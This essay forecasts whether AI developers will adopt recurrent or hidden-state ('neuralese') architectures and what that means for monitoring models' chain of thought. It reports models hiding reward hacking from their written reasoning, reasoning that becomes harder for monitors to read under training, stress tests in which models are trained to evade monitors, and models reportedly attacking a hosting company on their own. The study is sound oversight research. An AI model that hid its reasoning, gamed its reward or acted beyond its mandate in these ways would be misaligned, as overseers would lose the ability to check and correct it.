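OpenAI's model Astra made the question urgent in September 2026. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary that quotes extensively from OpenAI's safety report on the model, describes tests of monitors that see only the chain of thought, only the model's actions, or both. Astra's chain of thought contained less evidence of misbehaviour than those of earlier models, partly because Astra writes less. Monitors that see only actions worked better on Astra than on its predecessors. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, said that monitors that see both, which the company uses in practice, still work reliably.

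The change in controllability was much larger. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra shaped it as instructed in 60.9% of cases. GPT-5.6 Sol managed this in 16.1% of cases, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra on mathematics problems without letting it write out its reasoning. It estimated a time horizon of about 30 minutes, meaning Astra could handle problems that take a person roughly that long. One commentator would have expected 5 to 9 minutes based on Astra's general capability. But AISI warned that contamination may have inflated the estimate. If Astra had seen the problems or close copies of them in training, it could have remembered the answers instead of working them out. AISI also had limited time and could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent. OpenAI doesn't offer the public a version of Astra that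 answers without reasoning, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement.

OpenAI attributes the decline to general capability. Korbak said that it came from a jump in intelligence, and neither from changes to the architecture nor from direct pressure on the chain of thought. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gives three causes of a gradual decline across models:

- Reasoning is increasingly mixed with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI has to supervise many of these.
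- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they don't verbalise anything.

Architecture is not on the list. Redwood Research considers the cause unclear but finds the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. The commentary goes somewhat further, arguing that the decline is too large for the existing trend in capability to explain and that recurrent depth is one of several possible causes. Pachocki's position in this debate is unusual because he also co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability, as *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out.

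If Pachocki's statement about Astra's depth limits it to about 200 layers per token, then at 86 operations per layer, a rough upper limit on its depth is 17,200 operations, about the same as the deepest open models. Raschka notes that the statement would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers and no loops.

To account for AISI's result by itself, a doubling of depth would have to make the time horizon three to six times as long as expected. That isn't impossible, because a few extra steps might be enough to finish a problem the model would otherwise fail to solve, and Redwood points out that doubling the depth is equivalent to years of ordinary growth. But it seems more likely that better pretraining explains much of the result and that depth or contamination explains some of the rest.

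OpenAI's November study slightly weakens the company's earlier denial, because it found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without text. It matters whether Astra uses those changes. OpenAI included Astra when it fitted the relationship between perplexity and no-CoT capability, which pulled the line towards Astra's score. According to Barlark, the December post refitted the relationship without Astra, and Astra then scored about 6.6 standard deviations above the line on one benchmark. If that figure is right, perplexity alone can't explain Astra's score, though contamination or better training data still could.

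Controllability probably has a different cause. The November study links it to reinforcement learning and model-generated data, and there is no obvious reason for a second loop to make a model better at shaping its text. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier model, had stronger control over its chain of thought than any model current in October 2026. Google's architectures are secret too, but this suggests high controllability existed before anyone reported a frontier model with loops.

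The trend also extends beyond one company. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) covers AISI's pre-release tests of frontier models. It reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable have weakened since May, some faster than AISI expected.

### How reinforcement learning can spoil the text

Even an ordinary transformer can learn to write reasoning that is less useful to a monitor. To measure this, researchers need a score that a monitor can't improve by flagging everything. *Monitoring monitorability* multiplies the share of bad cases that the monitor catches by the share of harmless cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags every case scores zero.

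The clearest damage comes from rewarding or penalising the reasoning itself. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which Cheng quotes, analyses a small experimental run of this kind. During training, signs of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task) rose by 26%, while words related to hacking became 61% less frequent. The model failed to mention 11.2% of its hacks at the start and 36.4% at the end. If the signs are a good count of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. In a comparable run where the training no longer took the reasoning into account, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

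*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that training can make a model's reasoning less informative even when the reward depends only on the output. One reason is that a model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may generalise and produce safe-looking reasoning as well. The other is that training reinforces the reasoning that led to a rewarded answer, so if safe-looking reasoning tends to lead to safe-looking answers, it becomes more common too.

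The effect of reinforcement learning that rewards only success at the task is less clear. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes the earlier evidence on monitorability as inconsistent. In March 2026, OpenAI judged that models' reasoning was generally easy to monitor and found that reinforcement learning reduced controllability, but by November it had found that reinforcement learning can increase it. Both results could be right if the effect depends on the tasks or on how much of the training data came from other models, but nobody has shown this.

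Some of the damage looks repairable. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add a stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. This stage needs no labelled examples. It also uses no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular one. They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable through earlier training, and monitorability improved in all three. In models with undamaged reasoning, it also helped monitors predict unsafe responses.

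This kind of repair is easier to imagine in a transformer than in a model with long hidden chains. A transformer's long reasoning still has to pass through its text, even if that text becomes uninformative, so a developer can try to make it legible again. Redwood Research suspects that this problem will be more tractable if models keep a low depth. In a model with a wide hidden channel, pressure to make the text legible could push the reasoning into the hidden states, and legible text would then be weaker evidence of what the model was doing.

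A fall in monitorability is therefore poor evidence that a developer has switched to recurrence. More reinforcement learning could cause both changes, or it could make the written reasoning of models that are still transformers less useful for monitoring.

### Whether people can read the hidden states

The main reply to these worries is that hidden states may still be readable. One simple tool, the logit lens, feeds a vector from the middle of a computation into the model's output layer and shows which words the vector favours. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention that it might also work on continuous thoughts, though they assume for their calculations that such thoughts are uninterpretable.

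The intermediate states of looped models can often be read. Marchenko and colleagues could use an early loop's predictions as drafts for speculative decoding, so the early states must often have been close to a recognisable word. The partial Sudoku solutions in InfiLoop were also readable, and the options that Coconut's hidden thoughts kept open were partly readable.

These examples show which answer a model is leaning towards, which is much less than a good chain of thought shows. Sudoku also has a known format for partial solutions, which makes them easier to recognise. If a looped model used its loops to decide whether to follow an instruction, the most likely next word after each loop might be "The", which would reveal nothing about how it was deciding.

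Other methods try to translate activations into full sentences. One is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published in May 2026. One part of the system describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. If the reconstruction is good, the words must have carried much of the information. But Redwood Research doesn't count the words as an interpretable step if the system has been strongly optimised for accurate reconstruction, because that training could turn ordinary words into a private code.

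A monitor can also work directly on activations, without producing text. Pachocki hopes to scale up the training of monitors that have access to the network's internals, and to combine them with chain-of-thought monitoring. This approach applies to both ordinary and recurrent transformers. Developers will need something like it even if they never change architecture, because models are becoming more capable without a chain of thought. In September, Pachocki expected confidence in monitoring to become an increasing bottleneck for AI progress.

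Long hidden chains would probably be harder to read than the activations of today's models. Written tokens start with the meanings people give them, and reinforcement learning adjusts how the model uses them. Hidden thoughts can get their meaning from gradients that make them more useful to later layers, whether or not a person would recognise that meaning. Redwood thinks this is an especially likely way for a model's internal steps to become hard to monitor. Butt and colleagues' soft tokens might be easier to interpret than Coconut's thoughts, because they mix existing word embeddings and need no gradients through the chain.

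Translating hidden thoughts into text would also take many tokens. A hidden vector of 5,000 numbers has room for 80,000 bits, while a 50-token description can hold at most 830, about 1% as much. The model may not use most of that room, but a developer can't assume so. Even at 50 tokens each, describing 10,000 hidden thoughts would take 500,000 tokens, and the written chain of thought they were meant to avoid might have been far shorter. A developer could translate a small sample and scan the rest with activation monitors, which need less compute. These tools would supplement the readable chain of thought of a model that loops a few times, but they would have to replace it for a model that thinks in thousands of hidden steps.

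## Set the probabilities and choose the signs to watch

Harder monitoring gives a developer a reason to turn down a recurrent design even if it would cut training costs. To turn all this into a forecast, we can split the outcome into four judgements, each made on the assumption that the earlier ones came true:

1. Reinforcement learning takes up enough of training.
2. The design works at frontier scale.
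3. It makes a model of a given quality cheaper to train.
4. OpenAI, Anthropic or Google ships it in its most capable public model by 31 December 2028.

Their product is the chance that recurrence spreads in the way the original argument describes.

### A worked example

All four judgements matter for token-to-token latent recurrence. Half of training hours is a sensible threshold for reinforcement learning's share, because at that share hidden feedback trained with three passes would roughly break even if it also halved rollout length. The numbers below are illustrative. The last column shows how the answer changes when one input goes from low to high and the others stay at their central values.

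| Judgement | Low | Central | High | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning takes at least half of training hours | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 4.2–5.7% |
| The design works at frontier scale | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.7–10.2% |
| It makes training cheaper | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 2.6–7.7% |
| At least one of the three companies ships it | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 3.1–8.2% |

The central values give

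0.85 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.50 ≈ 5%

The 5% estimate is rough, since it falls to 0.4% with every input low and rises to 27% with every input high. The biggest uncertainty is whether the design works at scale, because the published experiments are much smaller than a frontier training run. The share of reinforcement learning matters least, even though the whole argument is about it. That share is probably above half already, so even if we were certain it would stay there, the estimate would rise only to 6%.

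Multiplying the probabilities of a chain of conditions can make an outcome look too unlikely if the forecaster forgets the other ways it could happen. A developer might ship a recurrent model that costs more to train because it gives better answers or costs less to serve. In the example, the design works in 30% of cases and also makes training cheaper in about 10%, which leaves about 20% in which it works without making training cheaper. If a company ships it in a fifth of those, the total rises from 5% to 9%.

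### Why developers might keep reasoning in words

People have written down an enormous amount of reasoning, so a model pretrained on it can reason in words before reinforcement learning begins. There is no similar collection of hidden reasoning to train on. Models also have to produce emails, essays and code, so a model whose hidden concepts were very different from those of ordinary language would have to translate them. If the concepts were similar, the model would gain little from reasoning in hidden states.

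Readable reasoning also helps engineers. When an agent fails, they can look for the instruction it misread and fix the prompt or the training task. Customers can do the same, though less easily if the developer hides the raw reasoning. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, gave Kahn an example from July 2026, when several OpenAI models attacked the AI hosting company Hugging Face on their own. Reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened. A company that expects more incidents has a selfish reason to keep its models' reasoning readable.

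Existing tools also favour transformers, because many programs that run agents are built to cut, summarise and resume a model's memory as text. This would probably delay a switch more than prevent it, since Moonshot wrote the caching software it needed for Kimi K3.

Some developers also say they want to preserve monitorability. Pachocki called strengthening chain-of-thought monitoring a core goal of OpenAI's current research. Before Pachocki replied to the reports about Astra, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the reports were true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few "redlines".

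The best evidence of what companies had done comes from METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. Its *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. METR asked whether any models had architectures that let them think in neuralese, and all four companies said no, according to *Total research transparency would be nice*, a Planned Obsolescence post by one of the people who ran the exercise. Reinforcement learning's share of compute had already grown a great deal by then, so growth alone had not been enough to make the companies adopt such architectures. But lawyers and communications staff had reviewed the answers, and OpenAI released Astra six months later.

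### Competition and the fear of a race

The forecast needs only one company to ship the design. If each of the three had an independent 20% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one did would be

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

which is roughly the 0.50 in the example. If a commitment to monitorability reduced OpenAI's chance to 5%, the total would still be 39%. If all three companies were down to 5%, it would be 14%. A promise by one company therefore does little unless its rivals make the same promise.

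The companies' choices aren't independent, because each watches what the others release. Several experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies copying the technique and expanding on it until people could no longer follow any of the reasoning.

That fear is more convincing for a few loops than for thousands of layers. Raschka's example of Nanbeige shows that looping had spread beyond OpenAI before the news about Astra, and it seems about as likely as not that a second of the three companies will ship a looped model by the end of 2028. But companies would race to add many more loops only if each extra loop improved the model, and in published experiments the gains level off early. If a new training method removed that limit, companies could raise the number of loops quickly, and the forecast for looped models would be much too low.

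Competition could also lead developers to adopt hidden states for memory. In *AI 2027*, the models' long-term memory is stored as vectors that a whole company's agents can share. A developer might adopt something like this because agents need to remember months of work, regardless of its effect on the cost of rollouts.

### Probabilities for the three designs

The table uses the same method for each kind of recurrence. Linear recurrence and looping can be trained in parallel, so they need no minimum share of reinforcement learning.

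| Kind of recurrence | Works at frontier scale | Works and makes training cheaper | Shipped after making training cheaper | Shipped without making it cheaper | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear recurrence in at least half of the layers | 90% | 50% | 35% | 2% | 37% |
| Looping to 10,000 heavy operations per token | 10% | 2.5% | 1% | 1.5% | About 3% |
| Token-to-token latent recurrence | 30% | 10% | 5% | 4% | 9% |

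Kimi K3 is strong evidence that linear recurrence can work in a very large model. The main doubt is whether linear recurrence beats compressed and sparse attention, which offer much of the same saving. The 10% probability for looped models may be too high, since no language model has reached even a ninth of the required depth.

### Training or serving

Even if one of these forecasts comes true, reinforcement learning may not be the reason, because a model also writes one token at a time when it answers a user. In the earlier example of a 10²⁵-operation run, reinforcement learning took 5.6 million chip-hours, of which about 4.2 million would go on generation. If answering users takes another 20 million chip-hours of generation over the model's life, reinforcement learning accounts for only 17% of all generation. A design that makes generation more efficient would then save almost five times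 as many chip-hours in serving as in training.

Serving can even pay for a design that makes training more expensive. Take hidden feedback trained with three passes, and suppose it shortens both rollouts and answers by a quarter:

| Phase | Transformer, million chip-hours | Hidden feedback, million chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7.5 | 9.6 |
| Generating rollouts | 4.2 | 3.15 |
| Learning from rollouts | 1.4 | 3.15 |
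| Serving users | 20 | 15 |
| Total | 33.1 | 30.9 |

Switching to a recurrent model adds 2.8 million chip-hours to training but cuts 5 million from serving. The company uses less compute overall once serving exceeds about 11 million chip-hours, even though reinforcement learning on its own gives it no reason to switch. These volumes are invented, and the calculation leaves out the compute needed to read prompts, but a popular model could easily reach them.

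Which models adopt recurrence first would help show why developers are adopting it. If the motive is serving, recurrence should appear early in cheap models with many users. If the motive is reinforcement learning, it should appear early in the models trained with the most reinforcement learning, including internal ones that few people use. Cursor's own training took up to 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5, and the company is now pretraining a larger model from scratch, so it is free to choose the architecture. If it stays with attention, that would be evidence against the idea that a high share of reinforcement learning pushes developers towards recurrence.

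A company could also use different designs for training and serving. If it generated rollouts with a recurrent model and then trained an ordinary transformer to imitate the result for its users, training would clearly be the reason for using recurrence. Converting a finished transformer to a recurrent model after reinforcement learning would suggest that the reason was serving. Lower prices for users wouldn't show which reason applied, because the same saving helps with both.

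If developers switch to linear recurrence, the chance that reinforcement learning is the main reason is probably about 25%. For token-to-token recurrence, it is about 50%. For deep looping, 10% seems high enough, because more reinforcement learning hardly changes its relative cost. The chance that developers switch mainly because of reinforcement learning, as the original argument predicts, is therefore about 9% for linear recurrence, 5% for token-to-token recurrence and well under 1% for deep looping.

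### What other forecasters expect

*AI 2027* predicts that the trade-off will look much better for neuralese by April 2027, because techniques will have improved and post-training will make up a larger share of training. The second reason seems to be a later addition, since *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* quotes a version of the passage in which research alone improves the trade-off. The current version also suggests that companies hadn't added neuralese in post-training partly because that stage was such a small part of training. That explanation has weakened as the share has grown.

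The date is not a firm prediction. In AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland says the team tried to get the main points right but had to fill in many details that were each unlikely. In July 2025 the team also pushed back its median date for a superhuman coder by a year and a half, though that revision was not about neuralese. A commenter in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* relays a later guess by Kokotajlo of about 8% a year for breakthroughs such as neuralese. At that rate, the chance of such a breakthrough over two years is 1 − 0.92² ≈ 15%.

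Public forecasting sites give higher probabilities. Manifold's *By what date will at least one SOTA reasoning model use neuralese?* is closest to the token-to-token forecast, because it lists Coconut as a design that would count if it reached the state of the art. Manifold's question about reasoning in latent space also counts looped models. Fabien Roger's question on Manifold is *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text?*, and Metaculus' *When will an AI model using neuralese recurrence be first released* (2025) covers any public release.

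| Question | Earlier forecast | Later forecast |
|---|---|---|
| First public release of a neuralese model | Median 19 June 2027 (Metaculus, August 2025) | Median 1 December 2027 (November 2025) |
| A leading reasoning model uses neuralese | – | 38% by January 2027, 54% by January 2028, 87% by January 2030 (December 2025) |
| The best model reasons in latent space, loops included | – | 39% by January 2027, 57% by January 2028, 65% by January 2029 (April 2026) |
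| A leading model trained to think in neuralese by the end of 2030 | 86% (Manifold, November 2025) | 70% (Manifold, February 2026) |
| Early transformative AIs mainly use text | 56% (Manifold, May 2025) | 47% (December 2025) |

All of these values predate the news about Astra. If Astra does loop, and the judge of the latent-space question considers it the best model, the event that traders gave a 39% chance by January 2027 has already happened. For the end-of-2030 question, an ordinary chain of thought that had turned into gibberish would also count, and that could come sooner than a new architecture. One pessimistic OpenAI researcher told The Information that the leading models' reasoning would become illegible in about a year.

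The 54% for January 2028 is harder to dismiss, because it comes from a strict question and is six times the 9% calculated above. But Manifold uses play money, and few people trade on these questions. Roger's question had only 10 traders, so a single bet could account for much of the change from 56% to 47%. *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicted that models would keep reasoning in text, but it also predicted that language models would plateau, which they haven't, so it is weak evidence against a shift to hidden-state reasoning.

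The outside forecasts still justify raising the estimate for token-to-token recurrence somewhat, since the 30% chance of it working at scale is little more than a guess about experiments that companies keep secret. About 12% seems reasonable, and anything from 4% to 25% defensible. The estimates of 37% for linear recurrence and 3% for deep looping can stay the same. Someone betting on these outcomes would have reason to use slightly lower probabilities, because the result would remain unknown if a switch stayed secret.

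### Signs to watch

Some news should change these probabilities much more than other news. The thresholds below are rough, but setting them in advance makes it harder to read every new paper as confirmation of what we already believe.

| Sign and threshold | What would reveal it | What it would change |
|---|---|---|
| A token-to-token model trained with at least 10²⁴ operations equals a transformer given the same hours, on rollouts of 32,000 tokens or more | A technical report with a matched baseline | Doubles the chance that the design works, and so doubles the calculated 9% |
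| Such a model needs half as many tokens for the same accuracy | Rollout lengths from the same report | Raises the calculated 9% to about 11% |
| Reinforcement learning takes over 75% of accelerator-hours in a general-purpose model | Hours for each training phase | Raises it by less than one point |
| Opaque serial depth above about 34,000, twice that of the deepest open model that reasons in text | A depth report checked by outsiders | Suggests more loops than the public statements about Astra imply |
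| Opaque serial depth above about 200,000 | The same report | Suggests that a model has crossed the line for deep looping or has long hidden chains between tokens |
| Linear recurrence in half the layers of a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google | A description of the layers | Settles the forecast if it is the company's best public model |
| A company that told METR it had no neuralese declines to answer again | The next round of METR's questions | Raises the chance that the company is close to shipping it |

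Another sign worth tracking is what models can do without written reasoning, because outsiders can sometimes test it. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues) estimates how long a task models can complete without any chain of thought. In its experiments on open-weight models, having 1.3 times as many layers was associated with twice the time horizon. If that relationship held, doubling the depth would lengthen the horizon about sixfold, so even one extra loop through the layers could show up clearly. But several confounders make the figure unreliable, and running the same layers again probably adds less than new layers would. A jump in this measure would be a reason to ask whether the architecture had changed, but wouldn't be enough to show that it had.

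### What companies could disclose

Most of these signs depend on information that companies now keep to themselves. On 10 September 2026, a week after Kahn's article, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asked AI companies to do three things:

- Report how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow, with opaque serial depth as the suggested measure, and have an outside party verify it.
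- Share what they know about how monitorability varies with architecture and training, and let outside experts see the unredacted results and run their own tests.
- Publish a policy on architectures that could allow much more hidden reasoning, including how the company would trade performance against monitorability.

The reports would cover every general-purpose internal model, including research prototypes, that is at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Outsiders might therefore hear of a new design well before its release. Redwood also wants companies to reveal roughly what fraction of their research compute and how many researchers they devote to such architectures. Those figures might be the most useful to a forecaster, because heavy investment would show that a company expects the design to work.

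Interviews with employees and a way for staff to report false statements could be enough for the verifier, who wouldn't have to see the architecture. A company could give its model's depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's, calculated by the same method. Or it could show how much a change improves the model's score without written reasoning compared with its overall score. If the score without written reasoning rises much faster than expected from past models, the change has probably made more hidden reasoning possible.

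Depth shows only what a design allows, so Redwood also proposes stress tests. In one kind, testers give a model an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and a monitor tries to detect the side task. The testers first ask the model to avoid the monitor, then optimise the prompt, and then train the model to evade the monitor. In another kind, testers examine real misbehaviour and look for the largest steps of reasoning that the model left out of its text. Redwood suggests reviews about every six months, and perhaps extra ones when a new method makes a model much deeper.

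OpenAI's November study has since reported that some architectural changes improve reasoning without text, a finding of the kind Redwood wants companies to share. Pachocki has promised details of Astra's architecture, which would add to this, but outsiders would still not learn about prototypes. A promise to care about monitoring is also weaker than a published rule about when to reject a design. One OpenAI job advertisement already mentions "preparing for potential losses of Chain-of-Thought monitorability".

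In Europe, a regulator may learn more than the public. Constantin reports that, under the EU's code of practice, the monitorability report that researchers asked for in 2025 is filed with the AI Office. In the United States, the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe and Winter argue in *Suspicious Minds* (2026) that gains in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI.

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organisation, would go much further. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes its Plan A, a verified deal between the United States and China under which frontier training centres would publish their architectures and training methods. These disclosures would answer nearly every question in the table, but companies would have to give up some of their most valuable secrets. The METR employee who wrote the Planned Obsolescence post likes the idea but expects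 a more limited system of outside audits. METR's own questionnaire shows what such a system can miss. METR's staff had to justify each question in advance by its connection to risk, so they could ask about neuralese, which they already feared, but could not simply ask the companies to describe their training in detail.
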